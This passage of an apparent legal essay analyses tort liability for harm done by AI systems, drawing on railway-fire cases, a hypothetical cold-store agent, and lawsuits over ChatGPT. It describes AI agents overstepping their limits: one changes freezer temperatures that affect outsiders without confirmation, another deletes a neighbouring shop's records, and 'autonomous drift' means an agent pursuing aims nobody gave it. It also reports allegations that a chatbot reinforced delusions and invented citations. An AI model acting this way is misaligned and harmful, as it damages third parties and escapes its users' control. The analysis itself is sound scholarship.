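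The railway warned that such a rule could bankrupt it. Lawrence replied that the railway was assuming it was better to spread a great loss among "a hundred innocent victims" than to put it on the wrongdoer. He also thought the fear exaggerated, since he had never heard of a train burning down a town. He held that a jury could find the loss foreseeable, and sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the railway was liable.

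The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Milwaukee and St. Paul Railway v. Kellogg* (1876). Sparks from a steamboat set fire to a tall pine grain elevator, and a strong wind carried the fire to Kellogg's sawmill, 538 feet away. The Court upheld a verdict for Kellogg because the jury was entitled to decide whether the loss was a natural and probable consequence that the railway company ought to have foreseen.

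Foreseeability became the general American rule. Even in 1871, Lawrence knew of only one other court, Pennsylvania's, that agreed with *Ryan*. The next year New York let a landowner right beside the railway recover, but it went no further. In *Hoffman v. King* (1899), a fire started in brush that the railway had cut and left beside its track. The fire burned for two days and crossed two miles of other people's woodland before destroying $75 worth of fences and timber. The majority refused the claim and admitted that its limit "may be somewhat arbitrary". It doubted that anyone could choose between one mile, two miles and ten, and feared that juries in different parts of the state would give different answers.

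New York's limit would work badly for AI. A flaw in the model reaches every customer directly, so each would count as the developer's immediate neighbour, but outsiders are usually one step further away. In the cold-store example, the 40 firms would lose because the logistics company stands between them and the developer, even though spoiled stock is the most predictable result of a wrong temperature setting. Under the rule in *Fent*, the firms would have little trouble on this point.

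### Fireworks, petrol and an empty cinema

A person, unlike the wind, can choose what to do. Hunt had to distinguish the best-known old case on this, *Scott v Shepherd* (1773). A boy threw a lighted firework into a crowded market hall. A man at one stall threw it away to protect himself and the goods, a second stallholder did the same, and it burst in the claimant's face and put out his eye. The boy had to pay £100. Chief Justice De Grey reasoned that the two men who threw it on had not acted freely, because they were trying to save themselves.

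It seemed to follow that a free and deliberate act would have excused the boy, and American courts often reasoned this way for a long time. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a railway carelessly derailed a tank car and spilled petrol into a street, where it exploded. The court held that the railway would still be liable if a man had lit the petrol carelessly, while lighting a cigar, say, but not if he had lit it on purpose, even though the claimant's injuries would have been the same.

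In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), an appeal from Scotland, the retailer Littlewoods had bought a cinema in Dunfermline in 1976, intending to replace it with a supermarket, and left it empty and unguarded. Children broke in, and somebody tried to start small fires, but nobody told Littlewoods or the police. That July, vandals started a fire that spread to neighbouring buildings, including a church. The House of Lords held that Littlewoods was not liable for the damage.

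Lord Mackay thought a reasonable owner who knew only what Littlewoods knew would not have expected the building to burn. Because human behaviour is hard to predict, he wanted a high degree of likelihood before a court made one person guard against another's wrongdoing. Lord Goff went further and said that people generally have no duty to stop others from causing damage. He accepted exceptions where:

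- the defendant has taken on responsibility for the victim;
- the defendant has control over the wrongdoer;
- the defendant has carelessly created a source of danger that others may foreseeably set off;
- the defendant knows, or could easily know, that trespassers are creating a fire risk on his property, and does nothing reasonable about it.

For the third exception, he gave the example of a villager who keeps the fireworks for a village display in an unlocked shed, and everybody knows this. If boys get in and burn down the house next door, the villager might well be liable.

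*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a student note in the *Texas Law Review*, traces how most American courts stopped treating deliberate wrongs as a special category. A court now generally asks whether the later act was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. Judge Posner's examples are a hospital that fails to watch a suicidal patient and a zoo that lets a tiger escape. Both are liable for the harm that follows, because they had a duty to guard against it.

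The claimant also doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted exactly how the accident would happen. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a building site, knocking a worker into a container of boiling liquid. The contractor had not fenced the site properly, and New York's highest court let a jury decide whether the accident was foreseeable. Some courts still treat a later crime as a stronger reason to end liability than a later mistake. A Massachusetts court excused a parole board when a murderer it had released shot a police officer.

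English judges start by assuming there is no duty and look for an exception, while American judges more often start from the risk the defendant created. The difference matters most when a developer is accused of failing to monitor its users. It matters less when the developer is accused of supplying something dangerous, because Lord Goff's third exception brings English law close to the American approach.

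### Five kinds of later act

A developer is least likely to escape liability when its customer used the model for its intended purpose. The logistics company put the agent in charge of refrigeration because agents are sold for jobs like that. Leaving the agent's permissions too wide was careless, but it was an ordinary and predictable mistake, so it should not excuse a developer that ought to have run the $300,000 test. Under *Derdiarian*, the developer would not escape liability just because nobody could have predicted the exact setting.

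Careless adaptation is a harder case, because whoever adapts the model may take over responsibility for the danger. In *Braun v. New Hope Township*, a farmer's tractor broke a "road closed" sign in the middle of a road. The township put the sign back lower down and at the side, and a month later somebody had an accident there. The farmer was not liable, because the township had known about the problem and botched the repair. A university that retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases also decides for itself whether the result is safe. If the developer failed to warn that retraining can damage a model's existing abilities, the university's mistake is what the warning should have prevented, and the developer should remain liable. If the university found the problem and used the model on patients anyway, the developer's position would be much more like the farmer's.

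Every large developer can be certain that some of its users are criminals, but foreseeing their crimes does not by itself make it liable. Like a car maker whose cars sometimes carry bank robbers, it is liable in negligence only if it was careless. The criminal's choice therefore matters only if the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. Under the modern American rule, the crime cannot excuse the developer if that precaution was meant to stop this sort of crime, as a filter for requests about making weapons is.

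Theft of a model's weights usually involves one crime by the thief and another by whoever uses the copy. Under the reasoning in *Watson*, the theft alone would probably have ended the developer's liability. Under the modern rule it would not, because the risk of theft is the reason for guarding the weights. Littlewoods won partly because its empty cinema was not especially dangerous and it had no warning of the fires. A developer would struggle to argue either point about a frontier model, which is closer to Lord Goff's example of a shed full of fireworks. Several leading developers have published plans for protecting their weights from thieves, which would make it hard for them to claim that they never expected a theft.

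The developer could still argue that the harm was not the kind its security was mainly meant to prevent. Suppose it should have guarded a model more closely because the model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and the thief uses it to write scam messages. Fraud was not the main reason for the extra security, so a court might hold that fraud falls outside the risk the developer had to guard against. The claimant would reply that any capable model is useful to swindlers and that the developer knew this.

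### Weights released to everyone

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can get them without stealing them. Someone who then removes the safeguards and uses the model to commit a crime does so by free choice, perhaps years later, on a computer the developer has never had access to. Under the older cases, these facts would be a strong reason to end the developer's liability.

The facts that help a developer blame a later person also make publishing a dangerous model risky. If a court finds the release careless because anyone could strip out the safeguards and the developer could never take the model back, then the person who strips them out has done just what the developer should have feared. Arguing that this person caused the harm then adds almost nothing to the developer's defence against the claim of carelessness. A developer would do better to defend the release itself,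 by showing that its tests found no serious danger or that the benefits of publishing justified the remaining risk.

Causation can still matter when a model becomes more dangerous after its release. Somebody may invent a better way to retrain it, or connect it to tools that did not exist before. Lawrence's test in *Fent* looked to the conditions at the time of the careless act, and he treated a high wind that rose afterwards as a new cause. A developer could argue that the new method was likewise a new cause. A claimant could answer that outsiders improve published models all the time, and that a developer should expect this as a railway crossing a dry prairie should expect wind. The claimant seems right about gradual improvements, which a careful developer would allow for before publishing. The developer has the better argument when the harm depended on a discovery that hardly anyone expected.

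It is also unclear how long this exposure should last. Foreseeability has no fixed end date, though harms further in the future are harder to call foreseeable. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would set an outer limit of five years for catastrophes.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Several lawsuits against OpenAI concern violence or threats by people who used ChatGPT. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so the user's act is the only one between the company's conduct and the harm. So far the courts have mostly decided procedural questions, and the claimants' accounts remain allegations.

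Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025. In December her executor, First County Bank, sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*). The bank alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions until he saw his mother as an enemy. It also alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overrode safety objections, and that Microsoft approved the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT despite knowing that safety tests had been cut short (Fortune, 2025). The bank says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full chat history.

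The bank's best answer to the objection that Soelberg did the killing may be De Grey's argument about the men in the market. If ChatGPT persuaded Soelberg that his mother was trying to kill him, he acted out of a fear the product had helped create and was not an independent wrongdoer. OpenAI could reply that Soelberg brought his illness to the conversation. How far the chatbot caused the delusion depends on evidence that no court has examined at trial.

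On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped the bank's case with eleven others, although the bank opposed this. The order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) also paused any challenge to the claimants' pleadings until a new judge took over, which delayed OpenAI's chance to argue that Soelberg's act ended its liability. The lawyers who asked for the grouping represented users who had been hurt or had died. Adams was the victim of somebody else's use, so her case raises the question of whether OpenAI is liable when a user harms another person, which theirs mostly do not.

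Soelberg's estate has sued separately in federal court, alleging that he and his mother would still be alive without his "relationship" with ChatGPT (complaint quoted in Courthouse News). In April 2026 Judge Seeborg refused to halt that case in favour of the state one because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal (2026)). He did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death.

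### The stalker's account

A woman suing as Jane Doe says that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false clinical reports describing her as abusive and dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. She filed her case in San Francisco on 9 April 2026. As Bloomberg Government reports in *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she alleges the following sequence:

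1. OpenAI deactivated the man's account after flagging it for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons".
2. The next day, a human safety team reviewed the account, which included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting.
3. The team restored the account.
4. Doe later reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict him.

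Police eventually arrested the man, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts.

If Doe can prove these facts, she has the strongest of the claims on foreseeability. OpenAI would have known about a particular man and particular targets, whereas Littlewoods never heard about the fires in its cinema. California also has a precedent in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the state's highest court held that a therapist who has reason to think a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI would say that it is not a therapist and cannot know each user as a therapist knows a patient. That answer is weaker if its staff had read the man's chats and switched his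 account back on.

On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The order was meant to prevent harm until then, and Kahn did not rule that OpenAI was liable. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, pointed out in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) that the user was not a party to the case and so could not defend his right to free speech. A duty to stop dangerous users will often raise this problem, because the company may have misjudged the person who loses access.

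### The shooting at Florida State University

In April 2025 Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University, shot and killed two people there and injured six. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, alleges that he asked ChatGPT how many people he would have to kill to become notorious, and when the student union was busiest. It also alleges that ChatGPT explained how to operate the gun minutes before the shooting.

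Florida's claims against OpenAI include negligence, gross negligence and a design defect. In its negligence claim, the state alleges that violence and death were foreseeable results of OpenAI's carelessness, but it does not explain why Ikner's own decision should not break the chain of causation. It may never need to, because its main claims concern deceptive and unfair business practices, for which a court can impose penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. To win those claims, Florida has to show that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, but not that ChatGPT caused the shooting. Winning them would punish OpenAI but would not establish that the victims' families could recover damages.

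In September a federal judge sent the case back to the state courts (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In October eight more states sued OpenAI, so nine state courts now have similar claims before them (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The new suits also mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety.

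A private federal lawsuit raises the question about Ikner's act more directly. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the company could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI has also invoked the constitutional right to free speech, but a victim's widow has told the court that this right cannot protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

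OpenAI's first argument is stronger here than it would be against Doe, unless evidence shows that somebody at the company noticed the chats. Millions of people ask innocently how guns work or when a building is busy. But ChatGPT had access to the whole conversation, and the widow could argue that a reasonable company would have built a system to recognise such questions when they appear together. This would shift the dispute from what OpenAI's staff knew to what its software should have detected, which depends mostly on what precautions were reasonable.

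### Rulings that would settle the question

An appeal court would have to decide whether a chatbot company owes any duty to people whom its users may attack. If it finds no duty, the question of intervening acts will not arise. If a court accepts OpenAI's free-speech defence, the case could end even earlier. A trial judge's ruling on the Florida State shooting would not bind other courts. The California cases may have wider effect, because the order grouping them sends their appeals to the First Appellate District, whose published decisions bind trial judges throughout the state.

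A court that found a duty would then have to decide how specific the foresight must be. If OpenAI only had to foresee that some users with delusions would become violent, First County Bank has a good chance of reaching a jury. If OpenAI must have had reason to suspect the particular user, Doe could still succeed, but the bank and the families in Florida would need evidence of what the company knew or should have noticed about Soelberg and Ikner. A rule based only on actual knowledge would discourage companies from looking at users' chats.

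It also matters whether a judge or a jury decides foreseeability. In *Fent* it was a question for the jury, while in *Hoffman* the judges decided it themselves when nobody disputed the facts. Companies are more likely to settle cases that are going to a jury, as the defendants in *Garcia* did, and settlements leave the law as uncertain as before.

None of these lawsuits would settle whether developers are liable for harm done with stolen or published model weights. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls and can close an account, so a ruling that it should have cut off a dangerous user would have little bearing on a developer that cannot do so. Settling the question would take a statute or a lawsuit by someone whom a criminal had injured using a stolen or published model.

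## Proving the cause and dividing the loss

Even if no later person's act excuses a careless developer, the outsider must still prove that the carelessness caused the harm. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without it, which lawyers call the *but-for test*. The test fails when two wrongdoers could each have caused the whole loss alone, because each can say that the other would have caused it anyway. American judges faced this problem when separate fires merged before reaching someone's property.

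### Two fires that met

In *Cook v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1898), a fire that the railway had carelessly started joined one of unknown origin, and the combined fire burned the claimants' property. Justice Marshall of Wisconsin's highest court accepted that if two parties had carelessly started the fires, each would have owed the whole loss, since nobody could separate the damage. But he excused the railway because the second fire would have done the same damage at the same time by itself, and nobody was known to be responsible for it.

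The same company lost in Minnesota. Casebriefs' *Anderson v. Minneapolis St.P. & S.St. M. R.R. Co* summarises the facts. Anderson said that an engine set fire to a bog beside his land in August 1918 and that the fire smouldered there until 12 October. Great fires swept north-eastern Minnesota that day in a wind that reached 76 miles an hour at Duluth, according to *McCool v. Davis*, another claim from the same storm. Anderson said the bog fire flared up and burned his property shortly before one of the great fires arrived. The company blamed fires from the west and north-west but could not show how they had started or clearly trace the damage to them.

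The trial judge told the jurors that if a greater fire had swept over the bog fire before it reached Anderson's land, the company would be liable only if the bog fire had still been a "material or substantial factor" in the damage. The jury found for Anderson, and Minnesota's highest court upheld the verdict in 1920. Under this *substantial-factor test*, the defendant's fire counts as a cause if it played an important part in the damage, even if the property would have burned anyway. A fire big enough to destroy the property by itself passes the test, but a few embers lost in a forest fire do not.

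The Wisconsin Supreme Court returned to the problem in *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.* (1927). Sparks from a railway engine started a fire north-east of Kingston's logs, timber and poles. About 940 feet from the property, it met another fire coming from the north-west. Either fire could have destroyed everything. The jury blamed the railway for both, but the court found no evidence that the railway had started the north-western fire.

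Justice Owen still made the railway pay for the whole loss. He thought a person must have set the north-west fire, because it was small, only a day old, and had no natural explanation. If Kingston had known who that person was, both wrongdoers would have been liable. Owen saw no reason to excuse the railway just because Kingston could not identify the other wrongdoer, since doing so would make the railway "a favorite of the law".

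He allowed two exceptions, which the railway had to prove. It might escape liability if its fire had joined one started by lightning, or one so much larger that it swallowed the railway's fire. The first exception is debatable. If lightning would have burned the logs anyway, the railway's carelessness left Kingston no worse off, but the railway was just as careless as if a person had lit the other fire. The instruction in *Anderson* did not depend on how the other fire started.

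American courts later used the substantial-factor test in many cases that did not involve merging causes. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2021) dropped it in *Doull v. Foster*, a medical negligence case, as "unnecessarily confusing". Juries there now apply the but-for test, even when a claimant alleges several causes. The court kept an exception for cases like *Kingston*, in which several causes operate at once and each would have been enough to cause the harm. The state's model jury instructions on *Premises Liability* (2024) include a separate instruction for "the rare case" of this kind.

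Two AI agents built by different developers could, on the same night, each send the cold stores a setting that would have spoiled the stock on its own. Under *Kingston*, if both developers had been careless, neither could escape liability by blaming the other. If the second cause were instead a power cut during a storm, a court that followed Owen might excuse the first developer.

Most AI cases will be more like Stein-Erik Soelberg's, where the dispute is whether the killing would have happened without ChatGPT. The substantial-factor test may not help the claimant much in such cases, because California's standard jury instruction on it normally excludes a defendant's conduct if the same harm would have occurred anyway.

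### Which engine, which model

A landowner also had to show that the fire came from a train, often without having seen the spark land. In *Niskern v. Chicago, M. & St. P. Ry. Co.* (1884), a federal court in Minnesota explained the order of proof under the state's statute. The landowner first had to prove that sparks or coals from the engine had started the fire. The company then had to prove that its engine was sound and its crew skilful.

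Judge Pardee, hearing a claim against the receivers who were running a railway, noted that the circumstances all pointed to engine 619. They made it reasonably probable, though not certain, that this engine had started the fire, and that was enough for the first step in proving the cause.

In *Missouri Pac. R. Co. v. Texas & P. Ry. Co* (1888), a company answered a claim over a fire with its master mechanic's sworn statements that certain locomotives were in good order. The claimant kept his award because the company did not show that those locomotives had caused the fire. A developer could make a similar mistake by producing good test results for a version of its model that was not running when the harm happened. Developers often replace their models, so the claimant needs to know which version was in use, what instructions it had and which other programs it could control.

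The best evidence of what caused the harm is usually the log, a timed record of what people asked the agent to do, what it replied and which outside systems it used. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that a single action can be shaped by many sources, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the text the model generates and messages from other agents. A log can show which of them led to the harmful step.

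A log may also prove causation where statistics cannot. Suppose the stock in the cold stores spoils when neither firm has taken its precaution. The developer's test would have prevented three out of four such accidents, so its carelessness probably caused the loss. The logistics company's limits on the agent would have prevented only two out of four, which is not enough, because a claimant has to show that the company's carelessness probably made the difference. But if the log shows that the agent raised a freezer's temperature by 25 degrees, and sensible limits would have blocked any change of more than five, the 40 firms can prove their case against the company too.

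Someone harmed outside the deployment seldom has the AI system's log. In an American lawsuit, they can ask the court to order the defendant to hand it over, though the defendant may resist, as First County Bank says OpenAI has. The EU's product liability directive goes further and has courts presume a defect if the defendant does not disclose the evidence. Yao would also let courts count a missing or selectively kept log against the firm that controlled the recording. Otherwise, a firm could protect itself by recording little.

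None of this helps much with a published model, because the developer has no log. *Kingston* would help the victim only after he had traced the harm to that model. The developer would then have to prove any claim that a second, larger cause was to blame.

### Sharing $12 million

When several parties cause a loss that cannot be separated into parts, a jury normally assigns each a percentage of the fault. Legal rules then determine who bears the share of a party that cannot pay.

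- Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own percentage.
- Under *joint and several liability*, each defendant owes the victim the whole loss, and the one that pays can claim *contribution* from the others.
- Under a threshold rule, only a defendant with a large enough percentage, most commonly 50% or 51%, is liable for the whole. The rest owe their own shares.

Suppose that all $12 million of stock spoils and that the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the logistics company, and 10% to a downstream user, a small firm that adapted the agent and has since gone bankrupt. Their shares are $7.2 million, $3.6 million and $1.2 million. The table shows who bears the loss after any contribution, both in this case and if the developer is bankrupt too.

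| Rule | Developer | Logistics company | The 40 firms | The 40 firms, if the developer is also bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $7.2m | $3.6m | $1.2m | $8.4m |
| Joint and several | $8m | $4m | $0 | $0 |
| 50% or 51% threshold | $8.4m | $3.6m | $0 | $8.4m |

The joint and several figures assume that the two solvent firms divide the bankrupt user's $1.2 million in proportion to their own fault, two to one. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, find that American law divides a missing share this way far more often than equally. In a 1983 California case, two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up paying 20% and 80% of the loss. If the law instead left the missing share with whoever paid first, how much each firm lost would depend heavily on which one the victims sued.

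Under a threshold rule, a small change in the percentages can greatly change how much plaintiffs recover. If the jury put 51% on the developer and 39% on the logistics company, the 40 firms would recover everything under a 51% rule. At 50% and 40%, they would lose $1.2 million. Courts may also have to add shares together. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court combined them, which took the employer over the state's 60% threshold and made it liable for the whole loss. If a court treated an AI agent as its deployer's employee, any fault in the agent's conduct would also count towards the deployer's total.

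Joint and several liability can be harsh on the logistics company, which would owe the full $12 million for 30% of the fault if the developer went bankrupt. But the 40 firms have no fault, and several liability would leave them with $8.4 million of the loss. Owen's reasoning in *Kingston* supports making the careless company bear the risk. Under several liability, Kingston could also have recovered only half his loss, since a jury allowed to assign fault to an unknown person could put half on whoever set the second fire.

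### Who gets the machine's share?

These rules depend on the percentages, and people do not always want to give them all to firms and human beings. In a real trial, the verdict form does not offer the AI system as a choice, so nobody can see how much blame jurors would have put on it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 199 Americans recruited online. Each judged two of four invented cases, all involving a $100,000 loss and a company that had both developed and deployed the system:

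- A fan made fake recordings of an influencer saying that she had been kidnapped, some of them without AI. A scammer used one to trick her husband.
- A man gave his friend a diet plan from a chatbot and advised him to fast as well. The friend had a kidney condition and ended up in hospital.
- An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later gave long excerpts to strangers. The author lost a book deal.
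- A restaurant owner asked an agent to speed up his website, and it deleted the records of a shop that shared his server.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system, then did so again after learning that an AI system cannot legally be at fault. Finally, the researchers explained how the percentages would turn into money, and a calculator showed the result. Two-thirds of the participants learned a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as joint and several liability or a bar on compensation for victims with half the fault.

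Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. The AI system received a share in 97 of the 389 usable verdicts. In 71 of those 97, the company did not take over all of that share, and some of it went to the victim, the user or both. One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the chatbot. Without the chatbot, the split became 25% for the author, 30% for the company and 45% for the editor, so the author would have lost another $15,000.

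The figure of 71 overstates the shift. If a participant scales up everyone else's share in proportion, some of the machine's blame moves to the victim and the user even though those shares stay the same relative to one another. Allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift away from the company in 26 of 95 verdicts. Those 26 were about 7% of all usable verdicts.

The cut-offs had little effect. Ten of the 258 verdicts under a cut-off rule moved across the cut-off after participants learned the rule, compared with three of 131 in the comparison group. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which raised the compensation from nothing to $51,000, and gave the same reasons as before. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself, but together they raised the share of results that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of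 0.3 to 7.6.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without leading juries to invent fault. The results give this some support, but unlike a typical jury, the participants all had university degrees, read a paragraph instead of hearing witnesses and lawyers, and decided alone instead of deliberating. Real jurors may never learn how their percentages affect what anyone pays. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Best and Donohue's comparison of real verdicts, in which juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where that would bar compensation. That study could not rule out other differences between the states as the cause, but it suggests that real juries may respond to cut-offs more than the participants did.

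The experiment is more relevant to partly careless victims than to the 40 firms. In every case the victim had done something the participants could criticise, such as ignoring two emails that recommended backups. Joint and several liability would not help a victim who was assigned the machine's share of the blame. One company was both developer and deployer, so the experiment also gives no evidence of how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer.

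The kidnapping case is more informative about proof of cause. Nobody could tell whether the scammer had used the AI recording or one of the others, and in one group 44 of 52 verdicts assigned no fault to the AI company. Those participants apparently wanted the source traced before they would blame the company.

### Colorado's rule

A Colorado law of May 2026, which replaces the state's earlier AI Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the rule applies only to claims under the state's anti-discrimination law, and only when automated technology covered by the new law has materially influenced a consequential decision about somebody.

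A rule of relative fault might help a job applicant screened out by biased software, since neither the employer nor the software's maker could put all the blame on the other without a comparison of what each had done. It would not help the owners of spoiled stock, because nobody discriminated against them. The rule also gives courts no method for comparing a developer that trained a model badly with an employer that used it carelessly.

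### Reading the log for the turning point

Yao proposes a method for that comparison when the system is an agent. A court would look at the particular step that did the harm and ask four questions that the log can answer:

1. Had a person given the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
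4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that affects outsiders or cannot be undone, without asking for confirmation?

Depending on the answers, the step falls into one of three categories. In *pure tool use*, a person controls each step, and ordinary product liability applies. In *collaborative planning*, either the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice that the person carries out. In *autonomous drift*, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it.

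Yao draws on older rules about people who work together. By analogy with the rule on independent contractors, Yao argues that a man who wanted a speaking slot at Davos should not automatically be liable for the sponsorship his AI agent agreed to. Whoever let the agent commit him to large payments without asking may be liable instead, though the man's share of the liability would rise if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to spend.

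When harm comes from a system's advice, Yao looks at what the system told its user. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They should have checked the citations, but a developer should share the blame if its system presents invented cases as though it had looked them up. Yao compares an agent's drift from its task to an employee's private business, for which the employer is not liable, and would make the developer strictly liable for designing an agent that could drift without checking first.

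The analogies explain why the user should be excused better than they explain why the developer should pay. A contractor, or an employee who strays from his job, can be sued for his own wrong, but an AI agent cannot. As Ramakrishnan points out, the law does not normally make whoever trained a worker pay for the harm the worker causes. Yao fills the gap with product liability, so the outsider still has to prove a defect, and an agent that went astray once is not necessarily defective.

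In the cold-store case, the logistics company set the goal, and the agent chose the wrong setting as a means of pursuing it and had permission to send it. The change affected outsiders, and nobody confirmed it. Under Yao's method, this would count as collaborative planning, and the next question would be who should have required confirmation. The developer could have built in a prompt before large changes, and the company could have limited the agent's permissions, so both might be at fault. The log would show what each had failed to do, but a jury would still have to choose between 60 and 30 or some other split.

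## Effects on care, useful activity and ability to pay

The liability rule a court applies after an accident also affects what firms do beforehand. A firm that expects to pay for accidents can take more care or do less of the activity that causes them. The economist Steven Shavell drew this distinction in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), and it accounts for much of the practical difference between those two rules.

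### How carefully and how often

In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care each time it does something risky. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as the firm spends more, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows that strict liability and negligence can each lead a firm to that level. A strictly liable firm pays for both the care and the harm, so it minimises this total when it minimises its own costs. Under negligence, a firm pays for the harm only if it spends less on care than the court requires. If the court requires the best level, the firm's cheapest course is to spend exactly that much and owe nothing.

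Strict liability and negligence differ in how they affect how often a firm does the risky activity. Each occasion costs society x + p(x)h. A strictly liable firm pays all of that, so it goes ahead only when the benefit is greater. Under negligence, a careful firm pays only x, so it goes ahead too often, and the problem is worse the more harm careful firms still cause. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find it negligent.

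Strict liability also gives people a reason to take precautions that a court cannot observe, such as checking the mirror often while driving. A court can't easily find out how carefully a deployer's staff read an agent's warnings, but a strictly liable deployer still has a reason to make sure they read them carefully.

Suppose that in the cold-store example the agent saves the logistics company $200,000 a year compared with a human dispatcher who never spoils the stock. The company spends $50,000 a year limiting the agent's permissions, which leaves an expected loss of $240,000. Under negligence, the company uses the agent because it gains $150,000 a year, while the 40 firms bear the expected loss. Overall, using the agent causes a net loss of $90,000 a year. Under strict liability, the company would have to cover the $240,000 itself, so it would keep the dispatcher.

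Now suppose the agent also cuts the cold stores' electricity bills by $150,000 and the company has no way to charge for this. The agent is then worth $60,000 a year to everyone together, but a strictly liable company would still refuse to use it. This example illustrates Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability. Which version is closer to the truth depends on how much of an agent's value its owner can collect, which will vary by use.

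The disagreement between Weil and Ramakrishnan about careless releases depends partly on this distinction. Weil treats releasing a model as a choice about activity, while Ramakrishnan thinks it can equally be a failure of care. He cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket there without a substantial risk, they should not play there. Ramakrishnan adds that custom tolerates scenic drives but not the release of a dangerous AI system. He is probably right about a reckless release. His argument is weaker for an ordinary model with a modest remaining risk, because a court is unlikely to call a developer careless for taking on more customers.

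Shavell's distinction also bears on the common-usage test. Shavell (2018), *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, accepts that courts should reserve strict liability for dangerous activities but rejects the requirement that the activities also be uncommon. When many people do something dangerous, more harm remains even after they all take care, which is a reason to discourage some of the activity.

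Victims can also expose themselves to more or less risk. In Coase's example, a farmer keeps planting beside a railway track because the railway will pay for any crop it burns. Shavell concludes that no rule based only on care can give both sides the right incentives about how much activity to undertake, so a legislature has to decide whose activity matters more. In the cold stores, the logistics company's activity probably matters more. The 40 firms could move their stock elsewhere, but they may not know that an AI agent sets the temperature.

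### What each rule does in the cold stores

With one logistics company, it is still cheapest for the company to limit the agent's permissions and for the developer to skip its test. The result changes if the developer supplies the same model to ten such companies, each handling $12 million of stock, because one test protects them all. The table shows what would happen under each rule if every firm could pay, the courts knew all the figures, and the firms did not bargain with one another.

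| Rule | Precautions with one company | Total cost | Precautions with ten companies | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | None | $480,000 | None | $4.8m |
| Negligence | Limits | $290,000 | Test and limits | $1.4m |
| Strict liability on the deployer | Limits | $290,000 | Limits | $2.9m |
| Strict liability on the developer | Test | $420,000 | Test | $1.5m |
| Strict liability shared equally | Limits | $290,000 | Test | $1.5m |

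Negligence gives the lowest total cost with either one customer or ten, although outsiders bear the remaining losses. Strict liability on the deployer costs no more than negligence with one customer but far more with ten, because no single deployer has enough at stake to pay for the test. Strict liability on the developer is wasteful with one customer but costs only slightly more than negligence with ten. The argument for making deployers pay is therefore stronger for a system built for one customer than for a model with thousands of customers.

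When firms share liability equally, each weighs only half of the harm it could prevent. Once the developer has run its test, the limits would prevent $60,000 of expected loss at each company. Setting them costs a company $50,000 but saves it only $30,000 if it bears half of the loss, so it doesn't set them.

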